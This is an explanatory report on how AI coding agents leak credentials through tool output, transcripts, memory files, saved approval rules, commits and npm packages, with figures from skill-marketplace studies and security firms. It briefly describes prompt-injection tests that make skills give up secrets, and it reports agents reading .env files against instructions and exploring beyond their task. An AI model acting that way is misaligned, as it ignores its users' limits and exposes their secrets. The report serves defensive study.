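# Keeping credentials out of the work that AI agents hand over

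## Credentials, agents and handoffs

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by using tools in repeated steps. Much of the work people give agents requires passwords or keys, for example to a code repository, a cloud account or a company's database. Agents also produce something for someone else, such as a change to a program or a note to a colleague, and sometimes a password ends up in it. This can happen without an attacker, when a tool prints more than its user expected or saves a file in a folder that the agent later shares. The problem is older than agents and already large. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites a survey that counted 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub, the code-hosting site, in 2025.

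### What a credential is

A credential, which programmers also call a secret, is any string that gives access to a system. Formal standards define the word more narrowly. The entry for *credential* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects definitions in which a credential binds a person's identity to a card or token that the person holds. The broader sense is more useful when the concern is that an agent might write the string into a file.

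Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sorted the credentials found around agents into nine types. These include API keys, which identify a program to an online service; OAuth tokens, which let a program into part of a user's account without the user's password; ordinary passwords; private keys for remote login; session tokens, which keep a user logged in; and database connection strings. A connection string is one line of text that can hold the database's address, a username and a password, so anyone who copies it to record which database they used may copy the password too.

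Many of these are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, without further proof. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession can use in any way that any other party in possession can. In the alternative scheme, the holder signs each request with a private key and never sends the key itself, so a log of the exchange contains nothing a reader could reuse. A bearer credential copied into a log works as well as the original, and the original keeps working too, so its owner has no reason to notice. Jones and Hardt call keeping tokens away from unintended parties the primary security consideration, and they advise against putting tokens in web addresses because browsers and servers routinely record those.

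Three properties decide how bad a lost copy is.

*Scope* is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. Leaking a key that can only read one table exposes less than leaking the administrator's password for the whole server. Under the OAuth standard, a server can refuse a request that exceeds the token's scope even if the token is genuine.

*Expiry* is when the system stops accepting the credential. Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of an hour or less for bearer tokens, and their sample server response sets it to 3,600 seconds. The same response contains a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens, so someone who copied the whole response could have access for much longer than an hour. Many passwords and API keys have no expiry at all.

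*Rotation* means replacing a credential and making the old one invalid. Microsoft's *Secrets lifecycle management* describes routine rotation, which keeps a secret from becoming well known over the years, and emergency rotation, for when a team is confident that someone has discovered the secret. Rotation is the main remedy for a long-lived credential that has leaked. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* puts it before any attempt to delete the text and says it may be enough to solve the problem.

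### How an agent works

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of a language model and ordinary software, with memory, tools and an environment to work in. Some tools only retrieve information, for example by reading a file. Others change things by writing files, sending emails or running commands. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the host, does everything else.

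Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a database migration (a change to the structure of a database, such as a new column in a table) and then to write a note for the colleague who will take over. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The host assembles the context, which is the text that the model can see at a given step. At the start it holds the developer's request, any standing instructions and some of the project's files.
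2. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call, say a command that starts the migration.
3. The host runs the command, with the permissions of some user account. On a laptop this is usually the developer's own.
4. The host adds the output of the command to the context, whether that is a success message, a long log or an error.
5. The model reads the longer context and proposes another call. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete and writes the note.

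Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle for its own software in the documentation page *How the agent loop works*: evaluate the prompt, call tools, receive the results, and repeat.

Credentials come in at the third and fourth steps. If the developer's account can already read the database password, nobody has to give it to the agent. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent can help with anything its user can do from the command line. Chen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In many frameworks, an installed skill inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it, including access to the configuration files where developers keep passwords. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that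 code gets its permissions from where it runs and no one grants access to each credential separately.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosts feed error messages, failing tests and logs back into the context so that the agent can correct itself. An agent could hardly debug without this output, but programmers wrote much of it for a person alone at a terminal, and some of it contains passwords. MITRE's *CWE-200*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, reproduces a real MySQL error that reports a refused login and prints the username and password in plain text. If a migration failed this way, the password would enter the agent's context without anyone having asked for it.

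People supervise some agents more closely than others. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete to agents that start tasks on their own. With a tool-using agent at level 3, the developer still approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the developer approves only the finished outcome, such as a deployed application or a proposed change to the code. A flaw can then reach shared systems before anyone has looked at it.

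### Handoffs and who reads them

A handoff, such as the migration note, is anything an agent produces for a person, another agent or a later session to review or continue from. The table lists the common forms and the people or programs that usually read them.

| Handoff | What it is | Usual audience |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | A saved set of changes in a code repository | Everyone who can read the repository, now or later; for an open project, the public |
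| Pull request | A proposal to merge changes, with a description and comments | Reviewers, automated checks and everyone else who can read the repository |
| Screenshot | A picture of a page or terminal, as evidence that something works | Whoever can open the ticket, chat or pull request that displays it |
| Deployment note | An account of what the agent ran and what remains to do | The team that operates the system, often through a shared ticket or channel |
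| Transcript | The record of a session, with tool calls and their results | The user; support staff or colleagues if the user sends it on |
| Memory file | Notes that the agent keeps for future work | Later sessions; the whole team if the file sits in the repository |
| Published package | Software that others can install | Anyone who can download it |
| Message to another agent or a later session | Instructions, findings or a summary of progress | The receiving agent, and anyone who can read its records |

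These audiences tend to be larger than they seem during the task. GitHub warns that after someone rewrites a repository's history, a commit may remain accessible in other people's clones and forks (their own copies of the repository), in cached pages, and through pull requests that refer to it. A colleague with an old clone can also accidentally restore the deleted text with two ordinary commands.

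Transcripts and memory files are easy to forget because nobody writes them for a reader. Stockholm University's *Claude Code*, a set of slides, reports that Anthropic's agent saves every message, tool use and result on the user's machine, while each new session starts with a fresh context and gets older knowledge from memory files. A password that the agent saw on Monday is therefore gone from the context when a new session starts on Tuesday, but it is still in Monday's transcript, and it comes back into the context if the agent wrote it in a memory file.

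Agents also differ in which other agents they can message. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent in Claude Code works within one session and reports only to the agent that started it, while the members of an agent team have separate contexts, share a task list and message each other directly. Any agent that receives a password in a message can copy it into its own handoff.

### Three conditions for an exposure

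Exposure means that a credential becomes readable by someone who should not have it. MITRE's catalogue defines the general weakness similarly, as sensitive information reaching an actor who is not explicitly authorised to have it. The catalogue avoids the word "leak", which in computing can also refer to problems that expose no information, such as memory leaks.

For an agent to expose a credential through a handoff, three things have to happen:

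1. The value reaches the agent or its files.
2. The agent, or one of its tools, copies the value into a handoff.
3. The handoff reaches someone not entitled to the value.

The words "or its files" matter because a tool can save the password in the project folder without the model ever seeing it. The agent can then commit the whole folder with one command. GitHub advises human developers against such catch-all commands and recommends adding files by name.

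In the migration example, suppose the agent's first login fails and the database returns an error that prints the connection string, including the production password. The agent corrects a setting, and the second attempt succeeds. To be helpful, it includes the commands it ran and the full log in its note, then posts the note to a ticket that several outside contractors can read. The colleague gets the information she needs, but the contractors can now see the password too.

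The developer could have prevented this at any of the three points. First, the agent could have started the migration through a tool that fetches the password itself and reports only success or failure, so the log would have contained no password to paste. A credential broker, a component outside the agent that adds the real credential to a request, works on this principle. Second, if the password did reach the agent's context, the note could have given the setting's name, `DATABASE_URL`, instead of its value, or a scanner could have removed the value before the note went out. Third, even with the password in the note, the developer could have avoided an exposure, though untidily, by opening the ticket only to people who already administer the database.

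It is also the most fragile of the three, because an audience can change long after the agent has finished, such as when someone adds a contractor to the ticket or makes a private repository public. A note that never contained the password stays harmless whoever reads it. MITRE makes a related distinction between code that puts sensitive information into something meant for sharing and code that fails to protect a resource that was supposed to hold the information. Cleaning the content fixes the first problem, while the second requires restricting access.

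Whether a reader is entitled to see a credential depends on both the reader and the credential. A colleague may be allowed to read the note but not to have the production password, so an exposure can happen within one company. The model provider is a less obvious reader. When the model runs on the provider's servers, each step sends the context there, so a password in the context has left the developer's machine before the agent starts writing the note. Whether that counts as an exposure depends on what the organisation has agreed to let the provider see.

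### Accident, attack and misuse

An attacker can bring about the same three conditions on purpose, for example by planting text that the model treats as an instruction to send a password somewhere. Chen and colleagues' definition of credential leakage covers both accidental and deliberate leaks, though they classed only 83 of their 520 affected skills as malicious and the other 437 as vulnerable. A password pasted by accident usually looks like a password, so a scanner that checks for common formats has a fair chance of finding it. But an attacker can ask for the same password in an encoded form, so a defence that is useful against accidents can still fail against a deliberate attack.

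Exposure is also separate from misuse, which begins when somebody uses the credential without permission. If the developer notices the note after ten minutes and rotates the password, the exposure has still happened, but the password in the ticket no longer works. If nobody notices, misuse may not occur for years, or it may occur undetected. A service that receives a valid bearer credential has little information about who sent the request. *Agent Authenticator* lists it as a failure that services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for, and a stranger with the same token would be just as hard to identify. Because misuse is so hard to detect, exposures are more practical to count, and an absence of known misuse is weak evidence that a credential is safe.

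### What makes a defence effective

A defence can reduce the number of exposures, limit who sees an exposed credential, or limit what someone who finds it can do with it. The University of Illinois' *Secret Management Resources for Software Developers* similarly advises its staff to issue less dangerous secrets, control access to them, and not keep any of them for too long.

Exposing fewer credentials and limiting the harm each exposed credential can do are separate goals, and a measure that achieves one may do nothing for the other. If the migration runs with a password that can alter only one database and expires within the hour, the contractors can still read it in the ticket, but it won't work for a contractor who opens the ticket the next morning. A scanner on outgoing notes may stop most passwords from getting out, but any it misses are as dangerous as before.

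Every defence also stops the agent from completing some tasks and creates work for the people around it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that safeguards which reduce catastrophic failures may also reduce an agent's usefulness or raise its cost. An agent that can't reach the database will never expose the database password, but it can't run the migration either, so a low count of exposures means little without the number of tasks the agent finished. The added work is harder to measure. Someone has to approve commands, investigate false alarms and, after a rotation, give the new password to every program that used the old one. People also work around defences that get in their way. If a rule stops the agent from reading the configuration file and the migration fails because it lacks a password, the developer may paste the password into the chat, which puts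 it in the agent's context.

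## How credentials enter an agent's context

A password can enter an agent's context when the agent opens a file that contains it, a program prints it, or a person types it. On a developer's own machine, it then usually ends up in the session's transcript. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not encrypt these transcripts, so only the operating system's file permissions protect them. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but keeps those from the desktop app until the user sets a limit. The automatic clean-up skips the agent's memory files, so a password the agent copied into its notes stays there until somebody removes it.

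### Five routes

Many projects keep their settings in a file called `.env`, with passwords next to harmless values such as a port number. If an agent opens the file to look up the port, the file tool returns everything in it, so every credential ends up in the context and the transcript, although the task needed none of them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls `.env` a convenience and not a security boundary, and describes a written instruction not to read secrets as a preference that nothing enforces. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes fixed login locations, such as the folder for remote-login keys, from a project's own secret files. A host can hide the login folders from every tool, but blocking access to a project's secret files, such as `.env`, stops some ordinary work.

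Credentials can also enter the context through environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines coding agents as if they were operating systems, every tool process, sub-agent and MCP server inherits the credentials stored this way. An MCP server is a program that connects the agent to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol. Inheritance alone adds nothing to the context or the transcript, and the copy normally disappears when the program ends. But if a program prints its environment in a crash report, or the agent runs `env` to find out why a setting is missing, the whole list enters the context.

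A program can also send its environment variables elsewhere without the model seeing them. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, includes a case based on a Claude Code bug report. The agent has to look up an error count with a metrics tool, which has an optional flag that attaches raw environment variables to the query. The testers planted canary credentials, harmless fakes that reveal a leak if they turn up elsewhere. An agent that uses the flag can still report the correct count, so the user may not notice that the service's records now contain the secrets.

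Requests to online services usually carry a token in a header, a line of information sent with the request. When a request fails, the obvious next step is to repeat it in verbose mode, and many tools then print the headers, including the token. The agent needed only the error code, but the token is now in its context and the transcript, and the agent may paste the whole printed request into a bug report as evidence. Some tools print tokens even when nothing has failed. Chen and colleagues found a skill for Google's office software that printed both the access token and the refresh token that renews it.

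With database errors like the one in the migration example, an agent that retries a failed login six times will have six copies of the password in its transcript. Errors also lead agents to explore beyond the task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) simulated harmless faults in a test environment and recorded what agents did next. When the file the user asked for did not exist, agents running GPT-5, a model from 2025, accessed local material outside the task in 53 of 72 runs. The researchers weren't counting credentials, but on a developer's machine that material could include the `.env` file.

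A user can also paste a credential into the prompt. In the *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), a collection of agent sessions, the most common form of leak in prompts was a pasted `.env` file with a short instruction, such as to continue from a failed run. The agent typically used the credential in its very next tool call. The value is then in the prompt, the command and the user's saved prompt history, and if the user permanently approves that command, the saved approval rule may keep another copy. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) note that a pasted key can also end up in memory stores, generated code and error reports. They work for Corvic AI, which makes a product that keeps keys away from agents, but their list follows from how agents work.

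### How often agents open secret files unprompted

The available figures come from small, informal tests by companies that sell a remedy. In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) put realistic fake secrets into six open-source projects and recorded everything that the coding agents sent to their model providers. He co-founded a company that filters such traffic. When he asked for help with setting up a project, every agent sent at least one secret in every project, on every run. That prompt gives an agent an obvious reason to read configuration files. Prompts that did not mention configuration led to fewer leaks. Two of the agents sent no secrets on one project, but every agent still sent at least one on each of the other five. Roleke also told the agents never to open the `.env` or `.yml` files, but some opened them partway through the task.

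grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads* describes a single task, adding about 20 lines to one file. Claude Code tried to read the environment variables of running processes 752 times and succeeded 256 times, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never tried. This comes from a trace of what the software opened on the machine, which is not the same as what the model saw. The host may have read those variables for its own purposes and passed none of them on.

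Individual users describe similar behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected user reports about agents and files, including one in which Codex read a `.env` file without permission while exploring a project to fix a test. A post on eve.gd (2026) describes a colleague whose instruction file prohibited Claude Code from reading `.env`, but Claude Code read it anyway. Together with Roleke's test, these reports show that a written instruction is not a reliable control. They don't show how often today's agents behave this way, particularly as newer models have replaced the ones Roleke tested.

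### Two counts of leaking skills

There is better data on skills, because marketplaces publish them by the thousand and researchers can read the code. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, and sampled a tenth of them. They then narrowed the 17,022 skills down in four steps:

1. They searched the code and instructions for words and formats associated with credentials, which left 8,679 skills.
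2. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find credentials passed to commands that print, save or transmit data. They also checked the written instructions for risky handling of secrets. This left 3,156 skills.
3. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction hidden in material that the skill processed. In 1,427 skills they saw at least one suspicious sign.
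4. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation declared. They cleared 907 skills and confirmed leaks in 520, with 1,708 separate issues.

The researchers sorted the issues into ten patterns. Six are kinds of deliberate attack, such as hidden code that gives an outsider control of the machine, and these account for 337 issues. The remaining 1,371 come from careless development:

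| Pattern | Typical case | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | A leftover debugging line prints a token | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | The author wrote a key into the skill's code | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure storage | The skill passes a password as part of a command | 110 | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | The skill leaves a private key in a temporary file | 5 | 5 |

Information exposure, mostly debug logging, makes up 73.5% of the careless issues, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. Chen and colleagues attribute this to hosts feeding printed output back into the agent's context. Developers have always printed tokens while testing a login, but when they ran the program themselves, the token appeared only on their own screen.

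Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for printed credentials on another marketplace, ClawHub, and found far fewer. Their static analysis of all 48,682 skills flagged 2,511 (5.16%) with code in which a value from an environment variable or a credential file could reach a print or logging command. In 433 of these, the lines around the print statement contained some evidence of a credential, such as a variable with "key" in its name. One of the researchers read all 433 and confirmed that 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a host name, a file path or the name of a credential.

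The true number is probably higher than 22. The researchers also read 100 of the 2,075 flagged skills that had no such evidence near the print statement, and six of them leaked. In five of the six, the code read the secret in a different function or file, so checking more lines around the print statement would not have caught the leak. Applied to all 2,075 skills, this rate suggests about 125 more leaks, with a range of roughly 60 to 260 because the sample was only 100.

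The 73.5% and the 22 are compatible because one is a share of leaks and the other is a count of skills. Printing could be the most common kind of leak in a marketplace where leaks are rare. The shares of skills are easier to compare. Chen and colleagues found information exposure in 2.1% of their sample, while Li and colleagues confirmed printed secrets in 0.05% of theirs, or 0.3% with the estimated cases included, which still leaves a sevenfold gap.

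Part of it comes from what each team counted. Li and colleagues required a real secret value to reach the output, so a masked preview of a key did not count. Chen and colleagues counted any exposure of login material to a channel that the skill had not declared and did not need. They also included skills that leaked only under attack. Of the 437 carelessly written skills, 237 behaved normally on ordinary tasks and gave up a credential only when the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the material. Those skills have a real weakness, but it is not evidence of accidental exposure. (The paper also states that 466 of the 520 affected skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown.)

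The methods also miss different things. Running a skill can reveal secrets created only at runtime, such as a token that a server issues at login, an advantage Li and colleagues acknowledge. But each run in Chen and colleagues' container lasted at most two minutes, and a debugging line that prints only after a rare error might never have run. Static analysis can find that line, but it can't always determine whether the printed value is a password or a port number, which is why so few of the flagged skills turned out to leak. The marketplaces may also differ, and neither study can separate that effect from the others.

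Snyk, a security company, used another definition when it scanned ClawHub, which had 3,984 skills at the time. It reported that 283 of them, or 7.1%, had serious flaws in how they handled credentials. These skills instruct the agent to pass keys and passwords through its context, which requires no print statement. The figures for ClawHub are therefore 7.1% for skills that tell the agent to handle secrets openly, 5.16% for skills that might print a secret, and 0.05% for skills that a reviewer confirmed do print one.

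Chen and colleagues' study is good evidence that leftover debugging lines are the first thing for skill writers to check. Li and colleagues' study is more useful to marketplace operators because it shows that blocking every flagged skill would mostly remove harmless ones. Neither study estimates how often a user's credential enters an agent's context, since that depends on how often people run each skill and on other routes, such as an agent opening `.env` by itself.

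### Whether entering the context is already an exposure

Li and colleagues treat a credential in the context as exposed, because the agent could reveal it in response to a malicious instruction later in the same conversation. But nobody unauthorised has necessarily read it yet. On a developer's laptop, a person who can open the transcript can usually open the original `.env` file too. If the organisation also accepts that the model provider receives the value, a password in the context of a private session has not yet been exposed, though it could be.

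GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers, and for public repositories it shows the session logs to everyone. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 of these sessions from 40,565 repositories for *AgentLogs*, without needing anyone's permission. The logs include the result of every tool call, so a password that a tool prints is public before the agent opens a pull request. The researchers did not count credentials in the logs. There may be fewer than in logs from developers' own machines, because each session runs in a fresh environment without the developer's local files. Some developers also publish transcripts of agents on their own machines, where that protection is missing. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 such sessions from developers who opted into a public logging tool.

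It makes sense to count credentials that enter the context separately from those that are exposed, and to check who can read the log before deciding how to respond when a credential enters the context. A credential in a public log needs to be rotated, but if the log is a private transcript, deleting the file may be enough if the organisation accepts that the model provider also received a copy.

### What the author of a tool can change

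The author of a tool is in a better position than anyone downstream to keep a credential out of its output. A scanner has to guess whether a string is a password, while the author usually knows which variable holds it. In most cases the agent doesn't need the value, only some fact about it, and the tool can return that instead:

| Situation | Risky output | Safer output |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the settings | `DATABASE_URL=postgres://admin:k7Rw@db1/prod` | `DATABASE_URL: set` |
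| Showing a failed request | `Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...` | `Authorization: [redacted], status 401` |
| Reporting on a migration | The full configuration and connection log | `Connected to prod on db1, 3 changes applied` |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends committing a template with setting names and blank values instead of a real `.env` file, and the first row works the same way. If an agent needs to know whether a variable exists, the name and the word "set" are enough. For request logs, Kenney and colleagues advise removing authorization headers, cookies, signed web addresses (which grant access to whoever opens them) and any secrets in the query part of an address, while keeping the identifiers that let someone trace the request.

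Redaction can make faults harder to find, for example when a stray space at the end of a key causes the failure. In that case, a tool can report the key's length or warn about the space without printing the key. Kenney and colleagues ran into a more typical case in their own tests. Their system sent a key in a header, but the service expected it in the web address, and the request failed with a message that the `api_key` variable was not set. They could find the mistake from that message without seeing the key.

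Both skill studies also recommend that hosts remove credentials from output before adding it to the context. This would help with tools whose authors never fix them, but the host, like any scanner, has to recognise a credential by its appearance. Tool authors have the same problem when they try to clean up an error message from someone else's library, because the password may appear in an unexpected form. It is safer to discard the message and write a new one from a few chosen fields, such as the hostname, database name and error code.

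## How tools save credentials in files that are later shared

A tool can expose a credential without printing it, by saving it in a file that is later shared. The best-documented case involves a button in Claude Code that lets developers avoid approving the same command twice. Apiiro, an application security company, reported on 5 November 2026 that the button saves passwords and keys in project files, and that more than a thousand files containing them were publicly readable on GitHub.

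### From an approval to a public file

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. Developers who get this question many times a day tire of it, a problem that iTnews, an Australian technology news site, calls approval fatigue. One of the available answers is "Yes, and don't ask again". In the database migration described earlier, that answer could put a password on the internet as follows:

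1. The agent has to log in to the database, so it writes a command that contains the password. It may have read the password in `.env`, or the developer may have pasted it into the chat.
2. The developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".
3. Claude Code saves an allow rule, which lets it run the command without asking in future. The rule goes into `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file inside the project folder.
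4. The developer or the agent commits everything in the folder and uploads it to a public repository.

With a dummy password, the file might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=dummy-pass-123 psql -h db1 -U admin -d prod -f add_column.sql)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `npm test` rule is a pattern that covers any command beginning with those words, and it contains no secrets. The `psql` rule is an exact command, so it includes the password. According to the French site menow.fr, the option Claude Code offered determines which kind of rule it saves, and the word "local" in the file's name describes its intended use and doesn't mean the file is encrypted.

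Apiiro reproduced the problem with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, two of Anthropic's current models, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than the models. A more careful model might put fewer passwords into commands, but ordinary software writes the rule and saves whatever the command contains.

Exact rules also accumulate. If the agent runs the same login with a different file name, the old rule no longer matches, so Claude Code prompts for approval again, and approving saves a second copy of the password. The same happens after somebody rotates the password, which leaves both the old and new passwords in the file. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening a settings file to fix an unrelated entry and finding 37 credentials in the approved commands. A security professional writes on the ironPeak blog about noticing only after a commit that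 the file contained database passwords and API keys.

### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro searched public GitHub for copies of the file, then looked for secrets in them. It also made a wider search that included older versions and other files that agents leave behind. The results are easy to confuse:

| What Apiiro counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Public copies of `.claude/settings.local.json` | 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories |
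| Copies with at least one secret | 1,122 files, with 1,379 distinct secrets |
| The same search extended to older versions, shared settings files and saved transcripts | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

The 2,539 secrets already include the 1,379. Some of the 2,539 came from transcripts and from a settings file that teams commit on purpose, but Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* attributes them all to the "don't ask again" button.

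About 1.1% of the public copies contained a secret. More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a database hosting service. Another 43 were logins for public servers, some for the root account, which controls the whole machine. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro identified 63 affected organisations. One was a database vendor that had exposed a management key for its own cloud service, and another was a software agency that had exposed a working-environment token for Square, the payments company. The exposed secrets also included the owner's password for a medical-records database.

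Apiiro did not test whether any of the credentials worked, since that would have meant logging in to other people's systems. According to menow.fr, Apiiro judged them by format and context, so some may have expired or been realistic test values. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed its key had been live.

The 1.1% comes only from published files, so it doesn't measure the chance that a given Claude Code user has a secret in this file. People who publish the file may be less careful than average, which would make the figure too high for users in general. But developers who know the file contains a password are probably more likely to keep it private, which would make it too low.

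The search also left out private repositories, where secrets are more common. GitGuardian, a secret-detection company, found that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain hardcoded secrets, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*.

UpGuard, another security company, had earlier collected 18,470 Claude configuration files from public GitHub to see which permissions developers grant. UpGuard remarked in passing that such files contain no credentials or other inherently sensitive data. If the share of files with secrets was the same as in Apiiro's collection, about 200 of UpGuard's files contained at least one.

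### Why Git did not leave the file out

Git, the program that records changes to a project, skips new files that appear on an exclusion list. A project can have its own list, `.gitignore`, which everyone who copies the repository receives. Each developer can also keep a personal list that applies to every project on one machine. Claude Code adds its local settings file to the personal list the first time it writes the file in a Git repository.

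The personal list protects that developer on that machine. Apiiro names three situations it does not cover: a folder that becomes a repository later, a clone on another machine, and a file that someone has already committed. The first can easily happen when a developer tries out an idea in an ordinary folder, approves a few commands, likes the result and only then puts the folder under Git.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to the findings on Hacker News. He wrote that the file does not belong in a repository, and that people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand because Claude Code excludes the file automatically. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the exclusion has gaps, and it conflicts with earlier bug reports. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), a user described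 the problem to Anthropic in August 2025. Later reports claimed that Claude Code sometimes failed to exclude the file at all, or wrote sensitive commands to a different file that Git did not exclude. An automatic process closed all of these reports after 60 days without activity.

Apiiro's data on commits also make a purely manual explanation less likely. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, the commit that changed the file lists Claude as a co-author. Cybernews takes this to mean that Claude committed the files, but a co-author credit doesn't show who decided to include them. The developer may have told the agent to commit everything, or may have chosen the files and asked the agent only to write the description. The agent may also have taken part in commits in the other 566 repositories, because anyone can remove the credit from a commit message. Still, the figure suggests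 that the agent often took part in the commit and that neither it nor the developer noticed the password.

Cherny recommended that users try auto mode and secret scanning on GitHub. In auto mode, classifiers handle routine permission requests so that users don't have to maintain a list of rules. When another commenter pointed out that auto mode can also save sensitive commands in the settings file, Cherny called it a "good catch". Auto mode may still reduce the number of saved passwords if people see fewer prompts, but some can still be saved. Secret scanning is worth doing, although two popular scanners each missed many of the files.

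He also wrote that the team would prototype some changes, including basic secret scanning in Claude Code and a way for auto mode to catch commands that contain credentials. TechSpot's 10 November article describes these as plans, with no fix yet released.

### Notes, transcripts and configuration files

Apiiro also found secrets in other files that developers had committed, including chat transcripts, agents' memory files, and handoff and deployment notes. Some were in the auto-approve settings for GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor, so the problem is not specific to Anthropic's product.

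A tool can safely keep its list of approved commands out of the repository, because nobody has to share that list to hand over a migration. A handoff note is meant to be read by others, so the agent or person who writes it has to leave the password out. The note may also go somewhere other than a repository. GitGuardian attributes 28% of the incidents it studied to leaks in collaboration and productivity tools, which a scan of the code alone would miss.

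Memory files are harder to classify because some are private notes for the agent and others are instructions that a whole team relies on. Apiiro recommends treating them, along with agent folders such as `.claude/`, `.cursor/` and `.gemini/`, as carefully as `.env`. That is sensible when deciding what to inspect, but if the whole of `.claude/` is excluded from a repository, colleagues will no longer receive `settings.json`, which is stored there and contains the project's settings, according to Anthropic's *settings reference*.

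Agents read instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`, at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* found that in more than eight out of ten cases where these files contained a credential, a person had typed it in, typically to get a tool working, and then forgotten to remove it. Changing how an agent saves approvals would not prevent this. A key in an instruction file also spreads further than one in a forgotten settings file, because everyone who copies the project and starts an agent there loads the key into a new context.

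Configuration files for MCP servers have a similar problem, partly because of the servers' own instructions. GitGuardian found that documentation for these servers often recommends putting credentials in a configuration file, and it linked this practice to more than 24,000 exposed secrets. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores the settings for a project's servers in `.mcp.json` and those for one user's servers in `~/.claude.json`, in that user's home folder. A developer who pastes a key into `.mcp.json` has therefore put a personal credential in a file meant for everyone on the project. Server authors could avoid this by giving an example that names an environment variable without its value.

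### The same file in published packages

A credential can leave a project without being in a commit. When a developer publishes software to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, the publishing tool collects files from the project folder on the developer's disk. If that folder contains `.claude/settings.local.json` and nothing excludes it, the file is published with the package, and anyone can download it.

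Lakera, a security company owned by Check Point, investigated this after the developer Kirill Efimov noticed the files in published packages. It monitored roughly 46,500 packages and reported in April 2026 that 428 contained the settings file. It found credentials in 33 files across 30 of those packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes the credentials as live, but Endor Labs' *secrets in ai generated code how coding agents leak credentials* quotes Lakera as saying only that the files contained credentials.

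That is about one settings file in 13, compared with about one in 93 in Apiiro's search. The gap could mean that people who publish packages use more credentials while they work, for example to upload a new version. The two companies may also have defined "credential" differently, and 33 files is too few to be sure. Both searches show that people publish this file by accident and that some copies contain secrets.

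Claude Code's precaution doesn't help with npm, because npm doesn't read a developer's personal Git exclusions. It has a separate list, `.npmignore`, and uses the project's `.gitignore` only when that list is missing. A developer can therefore keep the password out of the repository and still publish it in the package. SecurityBrief reports that the researchers advise adding the `.claude` folder to `.npmignore` and doing a dry run before each release, which lists the package's contents without publishing it. Developers who already specify which files to include should check too, and should look through versions they released while using Claude Code.

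Steve Giguere of Check Point concludes that established habits for keeping secrets out of software don't automatically extend to the files that AI assistants create. Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and ordinary zip archives can include the file in the same way. Each has its own way of excluding files, and a developer has to remember all of them.

### Whether commits made with agents leak more

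GitGuardian's figures are the broadest evidence on whether coding agents make leaks more common. In 2025, about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, roughly twice the rate across public GitHub. Leaks of credentials for AI services rose 81% over the year.

The comparison does not show that Claude Code causes the extra leaks. Agents can write code quickly, so their commits may be larger than average, and a larger commit is more likely to contain a secret even when the rate per line is the same. People may also use agents more for new projects, which need many keys during set-up, and those who use agents may have less programming experience than other GitHub users. A person may also have typed some of the keys in Claude Code commits, as Radware found for most keys in instruction files. A fairer test would compare the same developers on similar projects, with and without an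 agent, and record whether the developer or the agent first wrote each secret into a file.

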